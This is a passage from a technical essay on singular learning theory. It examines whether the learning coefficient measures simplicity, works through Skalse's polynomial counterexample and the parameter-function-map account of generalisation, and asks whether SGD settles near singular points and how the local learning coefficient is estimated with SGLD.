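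Murfet and colleagues also calculated a value of 8 for the five-unit case by assuming that the loss is quadratic there. Their estimate was much lower, which they took as evidence that the loss isn't quadratic. But rescaling the five units accounts for every direction in which the function stays the same to first order, so the loss should be quadratic in the other 16 directions. The estimates are probably too low by a factor of about ten. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the prediction, though direct counting supports it well in this family of functions.

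### Skalse's polynomial

Skalse's main counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit it. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ because the weights can move in more directions without changing the function. If so, a preference for lower λ would favour x⁴ over the simpler constant function.

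The first version of the post had the coefficients in the opposite order, with a product of five parameters multiplying x⁴. A commenter objected that this made the constant the more degenerate solution. Skalse agreed that the parameters were "the wrong way around" and swapped them.

But neither version has the difference in λ that Skalse describes. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, the loss behaves like the sum of their squared errors. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their contributions to λ add. A non-zero coefficient contributes 1/2, because the loss is quadratic in one direction and flat in the rest. A zero coefficient made from k parameters also contributes 1/2, because its loss is a squared product like w₁²w₂². So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can represent. Skalse counted free directions, but at a typical weight setting the constant and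 x⁴ each leave ten directions free.

Only the multiplicity m differs. It is k for a zero coefficient made from k parameters and 1 for a non-zero coefficient, and the values of m − 1 add across coefficients.

| Version of the post | λ, both functions | m for f(x) = 1 | m for f(x) = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5/2 | 11 | 7 |
| Corrected | 5/2 | 7 | 11 |

In the original version, the constant has the higher m and is therefore slightly more degenerate. In the corrected version, x⁴ is slightly more degenerate, so Skalse is right about the direction of the preference. However, the preference comes from powers of a logarithm, not from a lower λ.

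If all the data are at x = 1, as in Skalse's example, even the difference in m disappears. The loss then depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Since θ₁ enters that sum on its own, λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every minimum. The model's bias towards one fitting polynomial over another depends on how much of the parameter space lies close to each, which λ for this dataset doesn't measure.

### A counterexample that works

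A model with two parameters is enough to make Skalse's logical point:

f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴

In this example, the more complicated function has the lower λ. If the true function is x⁴ plus a constant, then b = 0 and the loss behaves like the squared error in a plus b⁶, which gives λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the true function is a constant alone, then b = −1. Near that value, 1 + b³ is approximately linear in b, so the loss is quadratic in both parameters and λ = 1.

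The extra flatness comes from the cube, as it did when v³ replaced w in an earlier example. The model f(x) = a + cx⁴ can represent the same functions, but λ is 1 for all of them.

Suppose the two-parameter model is fitted to only one example, x = 1, y = 1, with a uniform prior on b from −2 to 2 and a wider uniform prior on a. The x⁴ coefficient is then within 0.1 of 1 when b is between about −0.46 and 0.46, but within 0.1 of zero only when b is between about −1.03 and −0.97. The posterior therefore puts about 14 times as much probability near x⁴ as near the constant, which favours the wrong function if the true function is the constant.

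One commenter dismissed Skalse's original example as pathological because they thought it had the same symmetries at every point. They argued that the symmetries that matter in neural networks exist only at some weight settings. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the hidden join between them can slide along the line without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden joins. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks but maintained that it depends on the parameterisation.

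The same objection does not apply to the model with b³, because its extra flatness exists only at b = 0. The form 1 + b³ is also not very far from real networks. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so when the layer's weights are zero, the input passes through unchanged. A network with many zero weights often computes a simple function, but which function it computes depends on the architecture the designer chose.

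λ also can't be a property of a function alone. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, embed Turing machines in a continuous space and show that two algorithms with the same predictions can correspond to singularities with different geometries. The network with two tanh units is a more elementary example, since an idle unit and a duplicated one give the same function different values of λ. You could define a function's complexity as the lowest λ among the weight settings that compute it, but that number would still depend on the model.

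### λ as a description length

In information theory, "simple" has a more precise meaning, and a function is simpler if it has a shorter description. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that λ is a description length in this sense. In their setting, a sender transmits n examples to a receiver who knows the network's architecture. The sender first transmits a probability distribution that the network can compute, then uses it to encode the data. If the model can reproduce the true distribution, the message is longer than the best possible code by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, the same terms as in the free energy formula, plus a bounded remainder.

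The proof covers the possible distributions with a finite grid, fine enough that some grid point is within about 1/n of the best fit. A finer grid would add more bits to the code than it would save in describing the data. The code for a grid point has length −log V, where V is the share of weight space that computes nearly that distribution. Because the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, −log V grows as λ log n by Watanabe's volume formula.

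This makes λ a measure of simplicity because the code gives short codewords to functions that take up a lot of weight space. Urdshals and colleagues call such functions "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias". In the model with b³, the codeword for x⁴ plus a constant is shorter than the codeword for the constant alone, by about 4.4 bits at n = 10,000, ignoring the bounded terms. The theorem helps interpret λ, but it can't show that low-λ functions are simple by any independent standard.

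Urdshals and colleagues also connect λ to quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. They compare the volume of one rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, which suggests that each of d weights needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits for a loss tolerance ε. They describe this argument as less formal than their theorem. The estimate can be too low, because the low-loss region can have a large volume and still be too narrow to hold the cell. With two weights and the loss w₂², for example, λ/d = 1/4, so the formula gives about ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. Rounding on an even grid takes about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, because the error in w₂ has to be below √ε and w₁ gets the same precision even though it doesn't affect the loss.

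The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. For each training checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding of the weights that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimated local learning coefficients were harder to compress, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). A loss increase of 0.5 is large, since the model then typically gives the correct next token about 39% less probability. The result shows that the estimates are related to how precisely a network's weights have to be set.

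It doesn't show that compressible networks generalise better. Within each model, the estimated coefficient increased during training, so the earliest checkpoints were the most compressible, largely because they had learned less.

An independent standard of simplicity would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats minimum description length and the learning coefficient as two different notions of simplicity. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length. Bushnaq's upper bound on the error of Bayesian neural networks also holds when new data come from a different distribution than the training data, a case Watanabe's result doesn't cover.

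### What Skalse and Murfet agreed on

Murfet's main reply to the polynomial example was that λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct solution within a particular model, rather than the complexity of a function in itself. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures how much information it takes to specify a program from scratch. Murfet accepted that a model could require a lot of information to refine a solution near a simple function and little near a complicated one.

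Skalse answered that this was the point of the example, because if λ measures the resources needed for refinement, we can't infer from it which functions a network prefers or how well it will generalise. Neither disputed the other's mathematics.

They also agreed that why neural networks do generalise well remains an open question. Murfet considered this harder to explain than how they can, and added that answering it would require explaining what makes a dataset "natural". Murfet argued that Watanabe's formulas still reduce the problem to explaining why networks have low loss, low λ and low singular fluctuation on such data. Skalse called this reduction "relevant and non-trivial" but thought that studying the parameter-function map would lead to an answer sooner.

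Skalse conceded that the polynomial is pathological and that a low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. Skalse also expected the theory to help explain abrupt changes during training. Murfet conceded that popular accounts had misled readers, and had met people who believed the theory had already solved the harder question. Murfet said the theory was useful at the time for understanding abrupt changes and the structures that emerge during training, not for explaining generalisation.

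Skalse complains that the theory leaves out the parameter-function map. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré objects that λ depends on that map, as well as on the prior and the true distribution. This is correct, and the model with b³ is an example. But Skalse's complaint is fair if it is about the general theorems, which establish what follows from a given λ but not which functions have a low λ.

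### The bias of the parameter-function map

Skalse prefers an explanation that several researchers, including Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and Ard Louis, had developed without using λ. Louis, a physicist at Oxford, writes that deep networks can fit almost any function to their training data, so they must have a built-in preference among the functions that fit. The researchers attribute this preference to the parameter-function map, because randomly chosen weights are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one.

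A simple example of this is a single unit that outputs the sign of wx + b, where w and b are independent standard normal numbers. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, there are eight possible patterns of plus and minus. Before training on any data, the two constant patterns are the most likely, with probability 1/4 each. The four patterns with one change of sign have probability 1/8 each, and the two alternating patterns never occur.

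Skalse summarises the claim for neural networks as P(f) ≈ 2^(−K(f)), where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f and K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Adding ten bits of complexity would then make a function about a thousand times less likely. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so experiments use substitutes. Skalse notes that the bias towards simple functions appears with many complexity measures, and that nobody has determined exactly which one describes it.

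Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review the evidence in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that the probabilities of different functions vary by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially with complexity. Teney and colleagues (2024) reported that, even before training, most of a network's weight space corresponds to functions of a characteristic, often low, complexity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023, published 2025), Mingard and colleagues moved networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which similar inputs can produce very different outputs, and found that the bias towards simple functions weakened and generalisation got worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the bias deliberately, although the same change can also affect how easily a network trains.

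One argument for the bias towards simple functions is very general, but a commenter on Skalse's post pointed out its weakness. You can describe a function by describing the parameter-function map and then picking out the weights that compute the function. Each bit can halve the remaining weight space, so a function that fills a share P(f) of the whole space takes about −log₂P(f) bits to pick out. The function's shortest description, whose length is K(f), can't be longer than this one. If the map is simple, P(f) is therefore at most about 2^(−K(f)), so a function that needs 1,000 bits can't be much more probable than 2^(−1000).

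But this is only an upper limit, so it keeps complicated functions improbable without making simple ones probable. For example, an ordinary feedforward network can't easily express a simple program with a loop. The same limit applies to ordinary polynomial models, some of which generalise badly. The commenter observed that neither the general argument nor singular learning theory explains why neural networks give low probability to so few of the simple functions that are useful in practice.

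Trained networks may also be simple for reasons that depend less on volume. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the total size of the weights small, which practitioners often do through weight decay, is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. If so, some of the simplicity of trained networks may come from a penalty on the weights rather than from degeneracy.

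### Rivals or complements?

Both accounts measure how much weight space lies near a function, but they concentrate on different parts of the answer. When m = 1, the volume of weights within a tolerance ε of the function is about c·ε^λ, so the number of bits needed to specify it is

−log₂ c + λ log₂(1/ε)

The parameter-function account is about this total at a fairly coarse tolerance, which includes the constant c, whereas λ is only its growth rate.

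Suppose one function has c = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 1/2, and another has c = 1 and λ = 1. The function with the lower λ takes up less volume until ε falls below 10⁻¹². Since the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, the difference in λ would outweigh the difference in c only after about a trillion examples. Murfet drew the same distinction when replying to Skalse, arguing that λ doesn't measure the size of the region a solution dominates, and that this size affects only the bounded term in the free energy.

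The parameter-function account therefore concerns a more relevant quantity for a network with limited data. *My impression of singular learning theory* makes a similar case using weights that can take only finitely many values. You can then count how many weight settings give each function, without needing the smooth limit. The post argues that if generalisation depended on that limit, it should have got worse as engineers moved to lower-precision numbers, and reports no sign of this. A commenter added that the idea of a biased parameter-function map goes back to the 1990s. Singular learning theory adds the result that volume gathers around singular points as the tolerance shrinks.

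Skalse concludes that the machinery of singular learning theory is unnecessary once you assume a map biased towards simple functions. That is reasonable if the question is why networks generalise at all, provided that training behaves roughly like random sampling from the weights that fit. But λ is still useful as a measurement. P(f) is the same for every weight setting that computes f, whereas λ can distinguish an idle unit from a duplicated one. λ also describes how the volume changes as more data rule out nearby functions, which a probability at one fixed tolerance doesn't. The accounts are compatible, but λ adds detail to the volume explanation rather than replacing it.

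### Do simpler functions make fewer mistakes?

There is a standard theorem that seems to support the last link in Hoogland's chain. Assign a probability P(f) to each function before seeing n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that classifies all the examples correctly has an error rate on new data of at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / n

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error rate is at most about 0.7% for a function with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and at most about 35% for one with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Pakman and colleagues describe similar reasoning for a learner that guesses weights at random until they fit the data. If the true function is simple and therefore probable, the learner needs few guesses and so has few chances to fit the data by accident.

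But the theorem's guarantee depends on how probable a function is, whether or not it is simple. You could give high probabilities to a few bizarre functions instead, and the guarantee would be the same whenever one of them fitted the data. Simplicity helps only if the functions behind real data tend to be simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies this as a gap in modern explanations of generalisation. Classical learning theory has a proof connecting generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the modern explanations appeal to the simplicity of individual models without such a proof.

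The same paper discusses research suggesting that the right bias depends on the task, and that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks is close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for tabular data. A network could therefore learn the simplest function it can represent and still perform badly if the task needs a different kind.

When asked why Kolmogorov complexity should be related to test error, Skalse answered that real-world problems are more likely to come from simple functions than complicated ones. Skalse acknowledged that this is an assumption about the world that mathematics can't establish.

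## Does gradient descent settle near singular points?

The Bayesian posterior in Watanabe's theorems concentrates around the most degenerate of the equally good solutions because most of the low-loss volume is there. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead follows one path through weight space and may stop at the first good solution it reaches. A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* objected that they saw no mechanism that would attract SGD to singular points.

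### Wandering along the valley floor

Hoogland and Sondej proposed such a mechanism. Late in training, training on a new batch of examples hardly lowers the loss, but random differences between batches still move the weights. They treat this movement as a random walk along the valley floor of the loss landscape and argue that the weights get trapped at singular points.

In their simplest model, the walker moves at random between neighbouring points on two rings that share one point. The shared point has four neighbours and every other point has two, so in the long run the walker visits the shared point twice as often as any other. With three rings, it visits three times as often. The shared point is still a weak trap, because with 100 points in each ring the walker spends only 1% of its time there, and that share falls towards zero as the points get closer together.

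Hoogland and Sondej also simulated a walker that could leave the valley floor, and it spent more time near a crossing than the standard formula from physics predicts. But the formula is exact for a continuous random walk with equal noise in every direction. It gives a long-run density at each point proportional to e^(−loss/T), where T is the strength of the noise. All points on the floor therefore have the same density, and the walker should spend more time near a crossing only if there is more low-loss space around it. Any excess over the formula's prediction presumably comes from the simulation's finite steps.

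Hoogland described the argument as hand-waving and accepted a reader's correction that, even if it works, it shows only where SGD ends up, not that networks near singular points generalise better.

### A crossing that barely attracts

Skalse's objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* uses a non-analytic loss with two weights, on which a random walk spends most of its time away from the most singular point, a crossing. The loss min(w₁², w₂²), which has the same form as the one Hoogland and Sondej simulated, shows how this can happen. Its low-loss region is two straight strips of constant width that cross at the origin. On the square from −1 to 1, a box extending 0.1 in each direction from the crossing contains about twice as much low-loss area as an equal box elsewhere on a strip. The box at the crossing holds about 10% of the total low-loss area, however small the tolerance.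 For the analytic loss w₁²w₂², the box at the crossing contained 33 times as much low-loss area as the other box at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because the strips widen towards the crossing.

Skalse points out that this doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorems, because any analytic approximation of the loss is flatter around the crossing and will attract the walker there. But the attraction can be far too weak to matter. The function w₁²w₂²/(w₁² + w₂² + 0.0001) is analytic and stays within about a factor of two of min(w₁², w₂²), except very close to the crossing. Half of the function's low-loss area lies within 0.01 of the crossing only at tolerances below about 10⁻¹⁷⁷, which would correspond to roughly 10¹⁷⁷ training examples.

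ReLU networks also have non-analytic losses, so Skalse doubts that crossings dominate in practice. But the simplest ReLU network behaves like the analytic example. For a·ReLU(bx), with standard normal inputs and a true function of zero, the population loss is ¼a²b². With a finite set of inputs, the constant can differ between positive and negative b, which leaves a kink, but the strips still widen. A kinked activation function is therefore not enough to remove the attraction. The valley walls also have to stay equally steep all the way to the crossing, and Skalse's argument doesn't establish that they do in deep ReLU networks.

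### Noise that pushes along the valley

The noise in SGD differs from that of a simple random walk because its strength depends on the weights. For a·ReLU(bx) with half the squared error as the loss, one SGD step with learning rate η replaces a with a + ηbg and b with b + ηag. The number g depends on the errors in the current batch and is the same in both updates. It follows that each step multiplies

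a² − b² by 1 − η²g²

If the steps are very small and there is no noise, this difference hardly changes during training. Starting from a = 2 and b = 1 with a true function of zero, gradient descent ends near a = 1.73 and b = 0. It reaches the crossing only from starting points where a and b have the same size. *Topology and geometry of the learning space of ReLU networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of restriction in larger ReLU networks. In these networks, idealised gradient descent confines the weights to a set that can be disconnected or have singularities of its own.

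Noisy labels change the outcome because they give individual batches a non-zero g even on the valley floor, so every step shrinks the difference between a² and b². With a learning rate of 0.1, one example per batch, and standard normal inputs and label noise, the difference halves roughly every 140 steps. When the true function is zero, the weights drift towards the crossing at a = b = 0. When it is 2·ReLU(x), the valley floor is smooth and has no crossing, and the weights drift towards its point of lowest total curvature, a = b = √2.

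Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient noise has this effect for a broad class of continuous symmetries, moving the weights systematically along the degenerate direction to a unique point. But λ doesn't determine which point that is. In the second example, λ is 1/2 everywhere on the valley floor, and the noise still moves the weights to one point. The effect also stops once a network fits every training example exactly, because every batch then has a zero gradient and SGD no longer changes the weights.

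*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024) reports simulations on small artificial losses. The table gives λ in the usual convention, and c is a positive constant. "Start" means the less degenerate minimum or valley, and "target" means the point the post treats as most degenerate.

| Loss | λ at the start | λ at the target | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + c)²(w − c)⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | Almost all runs crossed to the target |
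| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 | 1/3 | Runs moved slowly along the valley towards the target |
| (w + c)⁴(w − c)⁶ | 1/4 | 1/6 | No run left the less degenerate minimum |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 | 1/4 | Runs stayed spread out along the valley |

The first result depended on a learning rate above about 0.007 and a sharp starting minimum. Batch size had much less effect.

The two-weight results follow from the noise. In the second row, noise pushes the weights off the valley floor, w₁ = 0, to where the gradient points partly towards the origin. In the last row, the loss is flat to higher order across the valley and the noise vanishes on the floor, so nothing moves the weights along it.

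In the last row, λ is 1/4 along the whole valley, including at the origin. Only the multiplicity is higher at the origin, so the Bayesian posterior favours that point only by a logarithmic factor. This weakens the post's example of SGD failing to find a more degenerate point that the posterior favours. Squaring the first factor makes a fairer test. For (w₁² + w₂²)⁴w₁⁴, λ falls from 1/4 to 1/6 at the origin, and the noise still vanishes on the valley floor, so SGD should get stuck on the floor here too. Extreme degeneracy can therefore stop SGD from reaching an even more degenerate point.

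### SGD as a sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021) tested the Bayesian picture by comparing functions instead of weights. They trained the same network many times and counted how often SGD found each function, meaning each pattern of answers on a set of test inputs. These frequencies correlated strongly with the estimated probability that random weights would produce the same function, given that they fit the training data.

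Skalse cites this work when dismissing the common complaint that singular learning theory models networks as Bayesian learners. One commenter replied that the difference between SGD and sampling matters more than people realise, because networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorise the examples instead. Another answered that memorising solutions also have some posterior probability, so the question is whether SGD finds them more often than the posterior predicts.

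Even perfect agreement in these tests wouldn't show whether SGD settles near singular points. The tests count functions, and all the weight settings on a fibre compute the same function, whether they are at a crossing or far from one.

The volume hypothesis extends the parameter-function account to training. If functions that generalise well take up much more weight space than those that don't, any method that finds solutions roughly in proportion to volume will usually find a good one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with methods that don't use gradients. One, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Another, pattern search, looks for better weights. With small training sets, both achieved test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

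An earlier study, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), trained VGG13, a convolutional network, with eleven gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. All thirteen versions generalised far better than a linear model, though some generalised better than others. Both studies show that good generalisation doesn't depend on a special property of SGD, at least on the tasks they used.

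Random guessing quickly becomes impractical as tasks grow. If random networks labelled examples in a two-class task like coin flips, fitting 20 examples would take about a million guesses. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The experiments with small training sets therefore can't show what volume alone would do in large networks.

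Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for models that multiply weight matrices together, guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider but better as the number of layers increases. So some architectures, but not all, supply a useful bias without SGD. A simple example suggests why. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and the model is the product of two random matrices. When the inner dimension is very large, the entries of the product are almost independent random numbers, so a guess that fits the known entries contains almost no information about the missing ones. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so its entries are strongly related.

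Other experiments isolated the effect of noise in SGD. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues trained image and language models on each example only once. Small batches, which have noisier gradients, did not lead training to better solutions. Their only benefit was that each gradient step took less computation. Noise therefore can't explain generalisation in models trained this way by leading them to better solutions, though it may matter when training repeats the same examples many times.

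### Unequal noise within a basin

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of the volume hypothesis. They think the strong version, in which training samples weights from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. They endorse a version that compares separate basins, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the initial probability of the neighbourhood around it.

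The strong version fails even for a simple quadratic basin. If one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 10, the posterior is about 3.2 times wider in the flatter direction, because its width is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature. If many networks start at random points, with equal spread in both directions, and follow gradient descent without noise, then after one unit of time their spread is about 8,100 times larger in the flatter direction.

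Adding equal noise in every direction eventually brings this ratio to the correct 3.2. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method, adds such noise to each gradient step, but Scherlis and Belrose note that fully sampling a deep network's posterior would take unrealistically long. Ordinary SGD has stronger noise in steeper directions. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the networks end up equally spread in both directions, so the ratio is 1. The distribution within the basin then no longer reflects how much low-loss volume lies in each direction.

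The weaker version avoids this problem because it adds up the probability over a whole basin. But two valleys that cross are parts of one connected region, so a rule for choosing between basins doesn't predict where on the valley floor SGD will stop. Scherlis and Belrose's main evidence, that deliberately spoiled networks have smaller basin volumes, is also about separate solutions.

### Collapse onto smaller networks

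The strongest evidence of attraction comes from *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies invariant sets, which are sets of weight settings that SGD can't leave after entering. For example, if a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, the unit receives no gradient and stays switched off. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. These are special cases of the idle and duplicated units described earlier, so a smaller network could compute the same function.

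Gradient noise can draw the weights towards such a set because the noise shrinks as they approach it. Each step then multiplies their distance from the set by a random factor. Suppose the factor is either 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. Averaged over many runs, the distance grows by 5% per step. But in a typical run the two factors occur about equally often, so the distance shrinks by about 20% every two steps (1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8).

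For one weight w with an invariant set at zero, Chen, Kunin and colleagues proved that the set attracts SGD, modelled in continuous time, if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and doesn't attract it if the sum is negative. L″ is the curvature of the training loss. D measures the strength of the noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so D″ is how fast the noise grows away from the set. When the noise grows fast enough, the set can attract SGD even where the loss curves downwards. For example, the loss ¼(w² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at zero. If the noise has strength ζ|w|, runs collapse to zero once ζ exceeds about 1.41, although the loss there is ¼. In higher dimensions, they proved a sufficient condition for attraction, but not a necessary one.

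In the free energy formula, the amount of extra loss that degeneracy can offset shrinks as the dataset grows. Stochastic collapse depends instead on the learning rate and batch size, so it can keep a network at a saddle point or local maximum of the loss even with a large dataset.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, because ReLU's extra rescaling symmetry could create larger invariant sets. After training, many layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units, but batch size had no such simple effect.

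They then trained networks at a learning rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before lowering it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 steps at the higher rate, but networks that stayed at that rate for longer had fewer independent units and higher test accuracy once it was lowered. This fits the idea that collapse improves generalisation, but the extra training at a high rate may have helped in other ways. The experiment can't isolate the cause because it didn't include networks trained on the same schedule with collapse prevented.

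### Diffusion on a fractal landscape

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, connect SGD to the learning coefficient directly. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which low-loss regions are the pores and λ acts as a fractal dimension that describes how their volume changes with scale. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. In their model, it grows as

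distance ∝ t^(d/2λ)

where d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads into the available space. They argue that d is at most λ in the long run when the learning rate is small, so the weights can move no faster than in ordinary diffusion. They also argue that regions with low λ slow SGD down because their larger volume traps it.

They tested the model on many fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, as well as on larger image and language models. In most of the networks they trained to convergence, movement closely followed a power law. The exponent was between 0.32 and 0.49 for three small language models, so doubling the distance took between about four and nine times as long. It was 0.004 or less for three image networks, so those networks had almost stopped moving.

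The MNIST networks also satisfied the predicted limit, with d below λ, but this is weaker support than it appears. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so d is below λ whenever the exponent is below ½, whatever the value of λ. The test therefore shows only that the weights moved more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. A separate result doesn't have this problem. Across the MNIST networks, the average estimated λ correlated strongly with the total distance the weights had moved when batches were large and learning rates low, but both quantities might increase simply because a network has learned more.

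The model also predicts that, if SGD reaches a steady state, its distribution is the Bayesian posterior distorted by how easily SGD can reach each region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker checked this on a simple dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. They trained many identical networks by SGD, used SGLD to approximate the posterior, and grouped the solutions into clusters. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior, but the two distributions almost matched after the predicted correction, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. They chose the correction's adjustable length scale by comparing the predicted and observed SGD distributions, which made a good match easier to obtain.

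SGD tended to find solutions with low λ. To show that it is biased towards them, you would also need to know how common low λ is among equally good solutions that SGD didn't find.

### Plateaus and lost detail

Singular regions can also slow training, a problem Shun-ichi Amari studied with several collaborators. In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari showed that the best solution of a smaller network can reappear inside a larger one as a line of points with zero gradient. Some of these points can be saddle points, where the loss stays nearly level for a long time before it falls. Chen, Lau and colleagues saw similar level stretches in their superposition network.

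The network a·tanh(bx) illustrates the delay. Suppose the true function is tanh(x) and both weights start close to zero, near the crossing of the lines a = 0 and b = 0, where the network computes the zero function. Each weight's gradient there is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are tiny. With standard normal inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, the weights need about 380 steps to grow tenfold, so starting at 0.001 instead of 0.1 adds about 760 steps before the loss falls noticeably. A network that starts exactly at the crossing never leaves, even with noisy gradients.

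Degeneracy slows convergence even near a minimum. Starting from w = 1, idealised gradient descent takes about 4.6 units of time to reduce the loss w² to 10⁻⁸, compared with about 1,250 for w⁴ and about 9,000 for w⁶. A network may therefore stay near a degenerate point because training is slow there, rather than because the point is a good solution.

Collapse onto a smaller network can also remove useful structure. Chen, Kunin and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network that learns from noisy outputs of another linear network. The relationship between inputs and outputs separates into components of different strengths, and SGD suppresses any component weaker than ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the size of the gradient noise. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. Suppression improves test error when the components below the threshold are mostly noise in the training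 data, as happened in their simulations. But SGD would also suppress a genuine component with strength 0.04. Lowering the learning rate later can let that component grow back, although this takes longer the closer its weights have come to zero.

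## Can the learning coefficient of a real network be estimated?

General formulas for the learning coefficient remain largely unknown, even for networks with one hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for these networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact algorithm, but only for models with two parameters. For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient from how much the loss rises at weights sampled near the trained ones. Edmund Lau, Zach Furman and colleagues describe the standard estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

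### From volume to average loss

Let K be the height of the loss above a minimum, and draw nearby weights with probability proportional to e^(−nβK). The number β is an inverse temperature. With β = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a flat prior, and a smaller β lets the samples climb higher. When m = 1, the volume of weights below height K is proportional to K^λ, so the amount of weight space at height K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The average height of the samples is therefore

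∫ K^λ e^(−nβK) dK ÷ ∫ K^(λ−1) e^(−nβK) dK = λ/(nβ)

and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. The population loss is unknown, so the estimator uses the training loss Lₙ and compares the samples with the trained weights ŵ:

λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(ŵ)]

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n. The earlier formulas for the posterior show why β = 1 would not work. Networks drawn from that posterior have an average training loss only (λ − ν)/n above that of the population minimum, where ν is the singular fluctuation, so the estimator would return λ − ν, which is zero for a regular model. At other temperatures it returns λ − βν, and with β = 1/log n the error βν shrinks as n grows. Using the best-fitting weights for comparison instead of the population minimum adds βC to the estimate, where C/n is how much lower their training loss is. In regular models C equals ν, so the two errors cancel.

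The samples also have to stay near ŵ, or they would describe some other part of the landscape. The estimator therefore draws weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − ŵ‖²)

in which the second term acts like a spring of stiffness γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that under some conditions on γ this soft limit gives the same coefficient as a ball with a hard edge.

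### One sampling step at a time

The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), with the spring added:

1. Start at the trained weights ŵ.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples and record the current loss on it.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss and multiply it by nβ.
4. Add the pull of the spring, γ(w − ŵ).
5. Subtract η/2 times this total from the weights, where η is the step size, and add independent Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight.
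6. Repeat for thousands of steps, discard the early ones, and put the average of the remaining losses into the formula for λ̂.

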